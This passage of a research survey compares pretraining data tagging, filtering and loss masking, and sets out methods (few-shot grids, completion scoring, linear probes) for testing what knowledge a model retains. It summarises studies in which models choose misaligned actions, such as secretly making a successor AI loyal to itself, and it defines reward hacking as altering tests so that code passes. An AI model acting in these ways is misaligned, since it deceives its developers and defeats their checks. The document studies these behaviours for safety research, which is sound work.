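Minder and colleagues ran a better controlled comparison, though of a different method. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. For one set of models, about 10% of the training documents included short first-person comments that judged the preceding passage by a written list of values. Half of the commented text was harmful. They trained an unfiltered model without comments. For the "filtered" model, they masked the loss on harmful documents instead of removing them. All the models then had the same post-training.

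Every version with comments resisted adversarial prompts better than both the unfiltered and the filtered model. This shows that keeping harmful text can lead to safer behaviour than leaving it out of the loss, if the training data includes an explanation of how to regard it. A comment of around 50 tokens carries far more information than a tag, so the result supports tagging only indirectly.

In a smaller version of the experiment, the researchers kept the comments but masked the loss on the harmful documents. The model then followed the list of values only about as well as the unfiltered model. Learning to predict the harmful text seems to have contributed to the benefit, although the researchers tested this only on models with 1.7 billion parameters.

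They also tested SafeLM, the model released by Maini's group. It had a lower attack success rate than their own small models but refused 33.2% of harmless requests, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for theirs. When they applied their own post-training to the pretrained version of SafeLM, refusals of harmless requests fell to 17.3% and the attack success rate rose. Part of SafeLM's low attack success rate therefore came from a general tendency to refuse. Maini and colleagues had found no such problem in their own test of 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful, so the size of the problem depends on which requests the researcher picks. Any report of attack success should include a count of refused harmless requests. If the model uses a search procedure that can stop when a tag appears, the report should count those stops separately, because the model has neither answered nor refused.

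### Choices about AI behaviour

The web has a lot of fiction and commentary in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. In the third study, Tice and colleagues tested whether a model trained on such text learns to predict this behaviour from an AI, and then behaves that way when told that it is one. They trained one 6.9-billion-parameter model on data that included this text and another on data filtered with a word list, which removed most of it. The word list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents.

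The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one aligned with what the developers want and one misaligned. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own. One set of scenarios came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the other from a textbook. The prompt told the model that it was an AI and asked it to answer with the letter of one action.

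| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI discourse kept | 45% | 40% |
| AI discourse removed | 31% | 22% |
| Kept, with added stories and articles about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |
| Kept, with added stories and articles about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |

Removing the discourse reduced misaligned choices by 14 points on the first set and 18 on the second. Guessing between the two options would give 50% misaligned choices, so the filtered model was not just guessing for lack of information.

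One possible problem with the comparison is that the unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position. The researchers asked every question in both orders, so a choice made by position alone counts as misaligned half the time. If a share $b$ of answers depends only on position, and the model picks the misaligned action at a rate $m$ in the rest, the measured rate is

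$$\frac{b}{2} + (1-b)\,m.$$

With most prompts, the models chose the first option between 40% and 60% of the time. At 60%, $b$ would be about 20%, and a true rate of 31% would appear as 35%. So this bias could explain only a few points of the 14-point difference.

Post-training reduced the difference much more. After the same instruction tuning and preference training, and with no system prompt (a standing instruction to the model), the two models chose the misaligned action in 35% and 31% of the article questions. The effect of filtering was only four percentage points. Tice's group trained one model per treatment because of the cost, so random variation between training runs could account for some of that.

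It is also unclear how far choices on a two-option test predict behaviour elsewhere. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a follow-up with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI, another on as many about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in reasoning. On the questions from Tice's group, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller differences. On realistic conversations and on tasks where the model acts as an agent, the aligned and misaligned copies did not differ consistently. OpenAI did not test the removal of AI discourse, so the study is not direct evidence about filtering. But it is a reason not to assume that the 14-point difference predicts how a deployed model would act.

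### A special token for a fictional character

Tice and colleagues also ran an experiment that superficially resembles tagging. They produced 28,872 stories, set in various places and periods, in which an entity named by a special token behaves well, following a list of principles. They added the stories to a late stage of training. When a prompt told the model that it was this entity, the model made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model.

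The token in these stories names a character, whereas a flag tag marks a category of text. The experiment did not put a token in front of unwanted text and then test whether the model could avoid that text without the token. The model with the stories had also trained on filtered data, unlike the unfiltered model it was compared with, so some of the improvement may have come from the filter. The stories also did much worse than the synthetic documents about aligned AI, perhaps because a long story contains few sentences about how the character should behave.

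The experiment offers some evidence that a model can associate a behavior with an arbitrary token, which tagging also requires, but it provides no information about a tagged model's latent knowledge.

### Does removing AI discourse leave a model unable to judge it?

A common objection to removing AI discourse is that the same text explains why certain behaviour is bad. In reward hacking, for example, a model gets a high score on a training task by exploiting a flaw in it, such as by altering the tests its code should pass. A model that has never read about reward hacking may try it less often, but training is imperfect and will sometimes reward it anyway. A model that has read about it could treat this as a known fault in the task, while one that hasn't has less reason to see anything wrong and may generalise from the experience in worse ways.

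Some of the results from Tice's group fit this objection. On personality questionnaires, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers think it had not learned well how an AI system should behave, which pushed its answers closer to chance. After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI made misaligned choices 27% of the time on the article questions, compared with 35% for the ordinary unfiltered model. In OpenAI's conversation tests, models trained on either kind of extra document did at least as well as those trained on neither. Training a model on text about bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training.

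Tice's group largely accept the point about context. They write that their filtered model is "likely ignorant" of the considerations behind harmful actions, and they favour adding good examples over removing bad ones. Their documents about aligned AI often describe a system that considers the misaligned action and rejects it, so the model learns about the problem and a good response together. With these documents in the training data, filtering made little difference. On the article questions, the unfiltered version chose the misaligned option 9% of the time before post-training and 13% after it, while the filtered version did so 4% of the time before and 16% after. They would still filter some narrow topics, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

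This reply supports adding examples, but it doesn't settle whether filtering alone causes harm. The filtered model still made slightly fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered one after post-training, which counts against the objection. However, the test used short scenarios that spelled out the options, and general knowledge that deception is wrong would be enough to answer many of them. None of these experiments tested the situation the objection is about, in which a filtered model comes across a flaw during training and has to recognise it without help.

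The answer may also depend on what the developer removes. Rathi and Radford showed with medicine that a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject missing from its training data, because it only has to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. However, they note that a filtered model can't easily learn different rules for two subjects if both are missing from its training data. Judging whether an AI system has behaved badly is harder than recognizing unfamiliar text, since the same words can describe good and bad conduct.

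### What a low score leaves open

If the tagged and filtered models both write no medical text in 4,096 samples, the samples can't show whether either model has learned that ulvarin treats Corran fever. Drawing more samples wouldn't help.

Refusals are no more informative. Minder and colleagues disabled refusals by editing the models' internal activations, and separately changed the format of the conversation. Each change made all the models comply with harmful requests far more often, and compliance rose most in the models with comments. Their low attack success rates had depended on a pattern of refusal that a small change could break. The search procedure used by Maini and colleagues has a similar limitation, since it can only discard harmful continuations that the model has already generated.

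A high score doesn't prove knowledge either. A classifier for medical text will flag "Doctors treat Corran fever with honey" as readily as the correct sentence about ulvarin. A filtered model that learned a few medical words elsewhere could write medical-sounding nonsense and score higher than a tagged model that has learned the right answer but never gives it. Likewise, the model that Maini's group trained on the safest text had a high attack success rate, but that rate doesn't show whether its answers were accurate.

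## Testing knowledge with tags, questions and few-shot prompts

The direct way to test whether a model knows that ulvarin treats Corran fever is to ask it, without changing its weights. The researcher asks in several ways, because a tagged model may answer wrongly under the clean tag but correctly under the flag tag, and a small model may fail only because it can't handle the question format. The researcher then compares the tagged model's scores with those of the filtered and unfiltered models.

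### A grid of tags and examples

The tagged model answers every question with the clean tag, with no tag, and with the flag tag. Each time, it answers first without solved examples (zero-shot) and then with several (few-shot), which makes six conditions. The filtered and unfiltered models answer without tags, using the same examples in the same order. The random-tag control is tested in all six conditions. If its scores differ between the two tags, something other than the link between tag and content is affecting the results.

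The researcher first sets aside some planted facts as examples. Of the 250 diseases in one row of the earlier design, 16 could supply examples and the other 234 questions. A second set of examples, about the imaginary villages, is also useful. Both sets show the model the question-and-answer format, but only the disease examples resemble flagged text. If the village examples raise the score as much as the disease examples do, the model needed help with the format.

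Tags in a test prompt have to appear where they appeared in training. A model trained with document tags needs one tag at the start of the prompt, while a model trained with sentence tags needs one for each example and one for the question. A flag tag in an unfamiliar place may have little effect, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the model has retained none of the knowledge being tested.

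| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The flag tag raises disease scores but not village scores | The model retained flagged facts, and the tag gives access to them |
| The flag tag raises both | The model mostly saw this question format after a flag tag |
| With no tag, disease examples help more than village examples | The examples signal that the text is of the flagged kind |
| Disease examples raise the filtered model's score | The examples leak answers or make guessing easier |
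| No condition beats the score on held-out facts | The model lacks the knowledge, or prompts can't reach it |

Testing six conditions also gives six chances of a lucky result. If a model knows nothing and each score has a standard error of 2.7 points, the best of six independent scores will average about 3.4 points above chance. The researcher can avoid this by using half the questions to find the best condition and reporting its score on the other half.

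### Three ways to score an answer

Researchers can test knowledge without questions by measuring loss on held-out text. They collect flagged documents that no model trained on and measure how much probability each model gives to the words in them. Rathi and Radford did this with medical research papers, after removing non-medical documents and words. They then worked out how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss as a filtered one. For their largest models, this was about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's training compute when medical tokens were removed from the training data, and about 1/30 when whole documents were removed.

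Loss is a sensitive measure, but it depends on vocabulary and style as well as facts. Suppose a 250-token page names ulvarin, the treatment for Corran fever, once, in three tokens, and a model that knows the fact has a loss of 0.5 on each of those tokens instead of 7. Its average loss on the page is lower by 3 × 6.5 / 250, or 0.078. A model that knows no more facts but is better at medical prose could easily reduce its loss by more than that. To isolate the fact, the researcher can score only the tokens of "ulvarin", then replace it with another invented treatment and compare the two scores.

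Measuring loss also favours loss masking, because masking acts directly on the loss. Rathi and Radford therefore also gave their largest models exam questions. Token filtering and document filtering had much more similar results there, because both left the models around chance on two of the exams. The difference was clearer in written answers to common health questions. A judge model rated the token-filtered models' answers roughly ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's, while document filtering reduced correctness less.

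Multiple choice is easy to score, but small models often can't use the format. Rathi and Radford found that below 1.8 billion parameters, even their unfiltered models did too badly on exam questions to show any effect of filtering. They also had to fine-tune the largest models on 122,000 general multiple-choice questions, which raised accuracy on similar questions from 23% to 66%. Researchers can avoid changing the weights by showing the model solved examples or hiding the answer options.

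In a completion test, the model sees only the question. *Deep Ignorance* scored each possible answer $a$ to a question $q$ by its average log probability per token,

$$s(a) = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|} \log p(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}),$$

and counted the question as correct if the right answer had the highest score. Dividing by the length $|a|$ stops long answers from losing just because they contain more tokens. With four possible answers, guessing still gives 25%, although the model can't compare them side by side. A stricter test has the model write its own answer. Nobody writes "ulvarin" by luck, but a model that has half learned the fact gets no credit.

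### When the options give the answer away

People who write multiple-choice tests often make the right answer longer and more carefully worded than the wrong ones. On the biology test in *Deep Ignorance*, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three language models that guessed from the options alone scored between 50% and 55%. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three got right, leaving 868. One filtered model got 57% of the removed questions right and only 34% of the rest.

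Some of the remaining questions can still be guessed. The best of the three guessers answered about 696 of the 1,273 questions correctly. Without the 405 easy ones, it would score about 291 out of 868, or 34%, and the other two would score 29% and 27%. The filtered models scored 34% and 35% on these questions, so most of what looks like leftover knowledge could be guesswork. However, the three guessers were all much larger models, so they may have been better at guessing than the filtered models.

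The researchers also ran a completion test, with these results:

| Model | Options shown | Options hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Filtered with a keyword list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Filtered with a keyword list, then a list and classifier in the last stage | 34.0% | 26.8% |

Hiding the options lowered the unfiltered model's score by about 7 points and the filtered models' scores by 11 and 7. Both filtered models then scored within about one standard error of chance, while the unfiltered model stayed 11 points above it. The two columns aren't perfectly comparable because they cover different questions. The completion test left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as a choice, but kept questions that the three models had guessed.

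### Anthropic's paired models

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic pretrained pairs of models to measure what filtering removes (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). One model in each pair trained on unfiltered data, and the other on data from which a classifier had removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models had the same number of training examples.

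On few-shot multiple-choice questions about the filtered subject, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. There was no significant drop on general tests. To express the loss of knowledge, the researchers subtracted the chance score from both results:

$$\frac{\text{filtered} - \text{chance}}{\text{unfiltered} - \text{chance}} = \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} \approx 0.67.$$

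The reported reduction is 33%, but this figure depends heavily on the chance score. If a model with no knowledge could get 29% by exploiting cues in the answer options, the ratio would be 1.8/4.7, or 0.38, and the reduction would be 62%. Models can probably exploit such cues to some extent, because the questions came from the same collection as the biology test in *Deep Ignorance*.

The question format matters just as much. For the last model in the table above, the same formula gives a reduction of 50% when the answer options are shown and 84% when they are hidden. A percentage reduction in knowledge is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the question format and the baseline.

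The experiment also showed why a developer should test the model as well as the filter. A large model given written instructions was the most accurate of six methods for detecting harmful documents in a test on synthetic documents. When Chen's group added that kind of classifier as a second step, the filtered model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than the unfiltered model.

Chen's group didn't train a tagged model, but they argue that conditional training still teaches a model the harmful knowledge, which adversarial prompts might bring out. They left to later work how much knowledge a filtered model can recover from examples in its prompt.

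### How examples can stand in for a tag

Examples can bring out flagged knowledge even when the prompt contains no tag. The reason lies in the weighted average that Castillo and colleagues use to explain tags. If $c$ is the text so far, $w$ the next token and $z$ a possible source of the text, a model whose prompt has no tag predicts

$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_z P(z \mid c)\, P(w \mid c, z).$$

The first factor is the model's estimate of which source it is continuing, and the second is its prediction of the next token given that source. A tag specifies the source, so only the second factor matters. Without a tag, the prompt writer can influence the estimate.

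Suppose there are two sources, flagged medical text and clean text, and the prompt is "Doctors treat Corran fever with". All the numbers here are invented. In flagged text the next word is "ulvarin" with a probability of 60%, and in clean text with a probability of 0.1%. From the question alone, the model gives a 20% chance that the text is of the flagged kind. The probability of "ulvarin" is then

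$$0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.001 \approx 0.12.$$

At 12%, it could easily lose to a common word such as "antibiotics".

Now the researcher adds three solved examples about other diseases. None of them mentions Corran fever or ulvarin. Suppose each example is four times as probable in flagged text as in clean text. By Bayes' rule, each one multiplies the odds of flagged text by four. The odds start at 1 to 4 and end at 16 to 1, so the model's estimate rises from 20% to 94%. The probability of "ulvarin" becomes

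$$0.94 \times 0.6 + 0.06 \times 0.001 \approx 0.56.$$

| Condition | Estimated chance of flagged text | Probability of "ulvarin" |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged model, clean tag | 0% | 0.1% |
| Tagged model, no tag, no examples | 20% | 12% |
| Tagged model, no tag, three examples | 94% | 56% |
| Tagged model, flag tag | 100% | 60% |
| Filtered model, with or without examples | None learned | 0.1% |

The examples only changed the model's estimate of the source, which gave it access to a fact about Corran fever already in its weights. The filtered model doesn't contain that fact, so the same examples leave it at 0.1%. In this case, the filtered model and the tagged model under the clean tag look identical until the researcher changes the prompt.

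According to the equation, examples should make no difference under the clean tag, because the tag already identifies the source. A real model may follow the tag less strictly, since an ordinary tag is just another token in the context and a long run of medical examples might outweigh it. The grid includes examples under the clean tag to test this. The result matters in practice because users of a deployed model can usually add examples to a prompt but can't change the tag.

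### Why a short question can understate knowledge

The worked example assumes that a tagged model is as good as an unfiltered one at estimating the source. The tagged model may be worse, because during training the tag usually supplied the answer. The best evidence is the experiment with artificial grammars in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*

The researchers defined 32 grammars by five two-way choices and drew each training sequence from one of them. They trained models with labels that revealed none, one, three or all five of the choices. Half of the sequences had these labels, and the other half had blank symbols in their place. At test time, every model got the first few tokens of a sequence without labels and had to finish it. The table shows how often the finished sequence followed the rules.

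| Choices revealed in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

With a five-token prompt, the models trained with three or five labels nearly always failed, but with 25 tokens they did at least as well as the model trained without labels. Measuring only the average loss on unlabelled text would not have revealed these failures, because it was almost the same for all four models throughout. At one early position, for example, it was 0.8867 for three of the models and 0.8866 for the fourth.

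The study explains the pattern by splitting the task into two steps. A model trained with labels first has to infer the labels from the prompt, then infer the grammar from the labels and the prompt. Training with labels makes the second step easier but the first one harder to learn. A long prompt contains enough evidence to make the first step easy too.

The same thing could happen with Corran fever. If the tagged model can't infer the source from a short question, it might default to the share of flagged text in the corpus, say 10%. The probability of "ulvarin" would then be 6% instead of 12%. The tagged model would score lower than the unfiltered one on a zero-shot test without a tag, even if both had learned the fact equally well.

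There are two reasons not to rely too much on this result. First, a clean or flag tag distinguishes only two categories, and the models with one label did about as well on five-token prompts as those with none, though their scores varied more. Second, the loss and accuracy results are hard to reconcile. Models with almost the same loss at every position should produce valid sequences at similar rates under ordinary sampling from their probabilities, so how the sequences were generated may have contributed to the difference.

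Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a much milder version of the effect in English. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with metadata in front of 90% of the documents and an empty tag in front of the rest. Their scores, averaged over nine general benchmarks, fill in part of the grid.

| Metadata in training | No examples, empty tag | Five examples, empty tag | Five examples, matching tag |
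|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 | Not applicable |
| Web address | 46.9 | 47.8 | 48.3 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 | 47.5 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 | 47.0 |

Examples didn't change the ordinary model's average, but they helped all three models trained with metadata, and a matching tag helped them further. Of the three kinds of metadata, the quality score, a rating from 0 to 5, is the most similar to a clean or flag tag. Without examples or a tag, the model trained with quality scores was 0.9 points behind the ordinary one. With both, it was 0.3 points ahead of the ordinary model's five-example score. On a test of common-sense questions with five examples, it scored 41.0 with an empty tag and 44.3 with the top quality rating, compared with 45.1 for the ordinary model. Most of its apparent deficit therefore reflected knowledge that it had but didn't use without the right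 prompt.

These differences are small, and some could be noise. The benchmarks also cover general knowledge, which appears under many tags, so they don't show how much a flag tag would affect facts found only in flagged documents. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (2025), found that detailed metadata made training more efficient but coarse labels made no noticeable difference. A simple pair of tags will therefore probably have little effect on how quickly a model learns in general.

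### Recalling a fact and reading it

A few-shot test measures recall only if the prompt doesn't contain the answer. *Deep Ignorance* showed how easily a model can make up for missing knowledge by reading. It used a language model to write a multiple-choice question about the abstract of each of 1,000 biology papers. The closed-book version gave the tested models only the question, and the open-book version added the abstract.

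*Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book questions but nearly as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book ones. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to understand and use them. The researchers suggest that the small gap on the open-book questions exists because the best answers combine information from the prompt with knowledge in the weights.

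Open-book questions are therefore a useful check on the whole grid. If a filtered model can name the treatment for Corran fever after reading a page about it, it understands the question, and its closed-book failure reflects missing knowledge. If it still fails, the question may be too hard for it, and its closed-book score is weak evidence about its knowledge.

Examples can also leak answers in less obvious ways. An example about the symptoms of Corran fever might mention ulvarin. If three of the four treatments offered in a later question have already appeared as answers in the examples, the model can find the fourth by elimination. Or the invented drugs might all have similar endings, so that after a few examples even a filtered model picks "ulvarin" over "honey". The facts left out of every corpus help to catch such problems, because if the examples raise scores on those facts, the improvement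 can't come from recall.

*Deep Ignorance* tested its models on real biology questions after giving them 16 solved examples that were not part of the test. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one, and filtering remained especially effective in the completion format. But when the small models from Maini's group were given examples meant to make them comply with harmful requests, the filtered model was substantially more vulnerable than the unfiltered one. This fits the distinction *Deep Ignorance* draws between facts and propensities.

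## Looking for knowledge in the model's internal states

Prompts reveal only the knowledge that shows up in a model's output. A tagged model might process "ulvarin" differently after a question about Corran fever than after one about another disease, yet still give the word a low probability. A probe can detect this difference because it takes the model's activations as input, which are the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a text.

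### Training a probe

The researcher collects texts and labels each one 0 or 1. The model then processes each text, and the researcher records the activations at one layer and one token position, often the last token. In a model with about a billion parameters, that might be 2,048 numbers per text. A linear probe gives each number a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

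$$p(y = 1 \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}.$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations. Training adjusts only the probe's weights $w$ and constant $b$, not the language model. The researcher then tests the probe on new texts. The layer is chosen using a separate set of texts, to avoid picking one that scored well on the test by luck.

The tagged, filtered and unfiltered models each need their own probe, since separately trained models arrange their activations differently. All the probes should use the same texts, layer and position. The researcher probes the tagged model with the clean tag, the flag tag and no tag in separate runs, and treats every text the same way within a run. If medical texts had a flag tag and the others had a clean tag, a probe could score 100% just by detecting the tag.

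### Concepts and facts

A concept probe tests whether a model separates flagged text from ordinary text. Its inputs might be medical pages labelled 1 and gardening pages labelled 0. A fact probe tests whether the model represents a particular answer. For example, "Doctors treat Corran fever with ulvarin" is labelled 1, and the same sentence with another invented drug is labelled 0.

Only the fact probe directly tests for retained facts. Rathi and Radford's filtered models, for example, did well on a concept probe but had little medical knowledge. Even so, most published comparisons between training corpora use concept probes.

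### Toxicity probes with and without toxic data

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tested whether toxic training data gives a model a clearer representation of toxicity. The idea came from an experiment with tiny networks that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions. The researchers measured how far each feature's direction $v_i$ overlapped with any other:

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|.$$

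The rarer a feature was in the training data, the more it overlapped with other features. In a model trained on little toxic text, the representation of toxicity might likewise overlap with those of unrelated concepts.

The researchers then trained models of the Olmo-1B design on C4, a cleaned web crawl, with varying amounts of text from the forum 4chan. They did not tag the toxic text. They probed and compared two models, one trained on C4 alone and one whose corpus was 25% 4chan. In each model, they fitted a linear probe to the last-token activations of each of the 384 attention heads, the components that move information between positions. They used 7,168 texts to train the probes and 1,792 for validation, all from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about demographic groups that people had rated for toxicity.

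Average accuracy was higher in the model trained with toxic data (p = 0.0002), but the difference was small, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18. The paper doesn't state the unit, but it is presumably percentage points, which would make the improvement about 0.9 points. For comparison, a single probe with 75% accuracy on 1,792 texts has a standard error of about one point. The researchers emphasized the best heads more, because the model trained with toxic data had more heads with especially high accuracy.

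The p-value needs some caution too. The paper doesn't name the test, and such a narrow interval would normally come with a much smaller p-value, so the two figures may come from different tests. The comparison is between the heads of two models, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary if the researchers retrained both. The model with toxic data was trained on more text in total (25.7 billion tokens against 20.1 billion), but that alone probably doesn't explain the result, since its average on eight general benchmarks was no higher.

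The researchers also fitted probes to whole layers and listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the best probe's direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the model trained on C4 alone and 11 for the model also trained on 4chan data. Both results suggest that the second model has a slightly clearer concept of toxicity, but neither experiment tested whether it remembers anything that 4chan users wrote. The study included two baselines trained with written toxicity labels, which resemble tags, but the researchers tested only their output.

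Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with toxic text. They continued the training of OLMo 1B on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of them from Reddit pages that had failed a toxicity filter. They trained probes on 8,000 online comments and tested them on 2,000 others. Recognition of toxicity improved when they added the toxic Reddit sentences, but not when they added only the harmless ones. It improved further when they masked the loss on the toxic sentences, so a model can learn to recognise flagged text without learning to predict it. A good concept score is therefore weak evidence that the model retained what the text says.

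### Probes on models trained with tags

Researchers have also probed tag-conditioned models for concepts, with results that seem to conflict. *Beyond URLs* probed models with 1.5 billion parameters for a text's author, topic and quality, leaving the tag empty. Accuracy on all three was lowest for the model trained without metadata. The probes were three-layer networks, and the researchers checked them by confirming that more capable models scored higher, rather than by using random labels.

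In the artificial-grammar experiment of *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, training with tags instead made the grammar of short texts harder to detect in the model's internal states. After five tokens of an untagged sequence, linear probes for its grammar were near chance on the models trained with three or five tags and did much better on the model trained without any. Most of this difference had disappeared by 50 to 100 tokens.

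Text length may explain the conflict. The probes in *Beyond URLs* read up to 100 tokens before making a prediction, but a sentence about Corran fever might have only ten. Without a tag, a tagged model could therefore fail a fact probe for the same reason it can fail a short question. The researcher can repeat the test with a longer medical passage before the sentence, using the same passage for every model and choosing one that doesn't mention any planted facts.

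### Building a fact probe

*Inside-Out* provides a good model for a fact probe. Its researchers took about 1,700 questions about things like spouses and manufacturers, and sampled 1,000 answers to each from the model. A linear probe scored each answer from the activations after the question and answer together. Knowledge of a fact was then

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}.$$

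In one case study, the question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. The two right answers and four wrong ones formed eight pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. The model Gemma 2 gave the right answer a higher probability in three pairs, while the probe ranked the right answer higher in all eight.

Ranking answers to the same question is a better test than judging single statements, because a model may represent "honey" as a doubtful treatment for Corran fever without representing the right treatment. The probe's advantage over output probabilities ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

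For planted facts, the researcher can write two statements about each disease, one with its own treatment and one with another disease's. Every treatment then appears once in a true statement and once in a false one, so its name alone doesn't predict the label. All the statements that mention Corran fever or ulvarin must be in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the probe can learn from its training labels that ulvarin is the right answer for Corran fever.

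The probe also has to train on facts the model knows. *Inside-Out* mostly used questions the model had answered correctly, but a filtered model knows none of the planted treatments. One solution is to train the probe on facts about the imaginary villages, which are in every corpus, and test it on other villages and on the diseases. If the filtered model's probe works for new villages but not for diseases, the failure is more likely to reflect missing knowledge than a bad probe. A probe trained on villages may not transfer well to medicine even in the unfiltered model, so the researcher should also train one on diseases.

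### When the probe learns the task itself

The main objection to probing is that the probe may learn the answers from its labels instead of finding them in the model. Even a linear probe, with one weight for each of 2,048 activations, can usually fit any labels on 1,600 texts perfectly, including random ones, so its accuracy on its training data is not evidence that the model knows the answers.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a control for this in 2019. The researcher trains a second probe of the same kind on random labels and subtracts its test accuracy from the first probe's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the formula for the difference, called selectivity:

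$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on random labels}.$$

Suppose a researcher writes each true or false statement about the 1,000 planted diseases in four wordings. For the control, a coin flip decides the label for each disease-treatment pair, and all four wordings get that label. These numbers are invented.

| Probe test | Tagged model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
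| Sentences split at random, real labels | 91% | 84% |
| Sentences split at random, random labels | 83% | 83% |
| Selectivity | 8 points | 1 point |
| Sentences split by disease, real labels | 72% | 51% |
| Sentences split by disease, random labels | 50% | 50% |
| Selectivity | 22 points | 1 point |

With the random split, the probe can score well on facts the model doesn't know. A probe that learned "Corran fever, ulvarin, true" from one wording can apply it to another, and in the control this works almost as well with random labels. This is why the probe seems to find 84% of the facts in a filtered model that never saw them. Splitting by disease prevents this. The probe's accuracy on the tagged model then falls from 91% to 72%, but this is 22 points above the control and much better evidence of retained knowledge.

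*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that, in tests of grammar, a control probe can score well by memorising words that occur in both training and test data. When the researchers removed the overlap in word sequences between the two sets, memorising those sequences no longer helped. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of small networks on artificial tasks, probes for one two-way task scored at least 99.97% on real labels, while control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% over ten shuffles of the labels.

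Limiting the size of the probe also helps. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared the selectivity of linear probes and small two-layer networks. If the larger probe has higher accuracy but lower selectivity, it has used its extra capacity to learn spurious patterns. A linear probe with a penalty on large weights is therefore a sensible default, and a larger probe is a useful second test when the linear one finds nothing.

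Testing a probe on random labels doesn't reveal every problem. If true statements happen to be longer or to sound more natural than false ones, a probe can use that difference and still have high selectivity. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for benchmark questions in training data, therefore also compares its probes with the best classifier that researchers can build from surface features alone. The filtered model is another good baseline. If its probe scores 60% on the diseases, a score of 60% for the tagged model isn't evidence of retention.

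A score at chance is also hard to interpret. *Excess Separability* points out that it shows only that a linear probe can't read the property at the chosen layer and position. For example, the fact might be in the weights but not active under the clean tag. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) addresses this with a power analysis, which estimates how strong a signal must be for a linear probe to find it. In the planted-fact design, the researcher can roughly gauge the probe's sensitivity by checking whether it finds village facts that appeared in only a few documents.

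### Does the researcher need a probe?

Sometimes the output probabilities contain nearly as much information as the activations. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. They measured how well different signals separated valid from invalid conclusions by AUC, the chance that a random valid conclusion scores higher than a random invalid one. A linear probe on the model's activations separated the two clearly, with an AUC of 0.964.

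But even without a probe, the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUC of 0.887. The model always scored "yes" higher than "no". Moving the threshold for the gap raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing the model four solved examples had almost the same effect. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe did only slightly better than the gap (0.989 against 0.980).

This explanation probably doesn't account for the hidden knowledge in *Inside-Out*. That study ranked answers to the same question, so a constant preference for "yes" would cancel out. *Inside-Out* also tests recall, while the other task tests reasoning from premises in the prompt. Researchers studying a tagged model should run both tests under the clean tag.

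| Output probabilities | Fact probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rank right answers higher | Above chance | The knowledge reaches the output, even if the model never states it |
| At chance | Above chance | The activations contain knowledge that doesn't reach the output |
| At chance | At chance | The model lacks the knowledge, or this probe can't find it |

Villuri and colleagues also show how much of a probe's score can come from plausibility. When they removed the premises, the AUC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817, because many of the false conclusions sounded wrong on their own. When the false conclusions instead swapped the roles of two things in the sentence, removing the premises lowered the AUC from 0.915 to 0.592. A similar test for planted facts would remove the disease from each statement and leave only the treatment. The probe should then do no better than chance.

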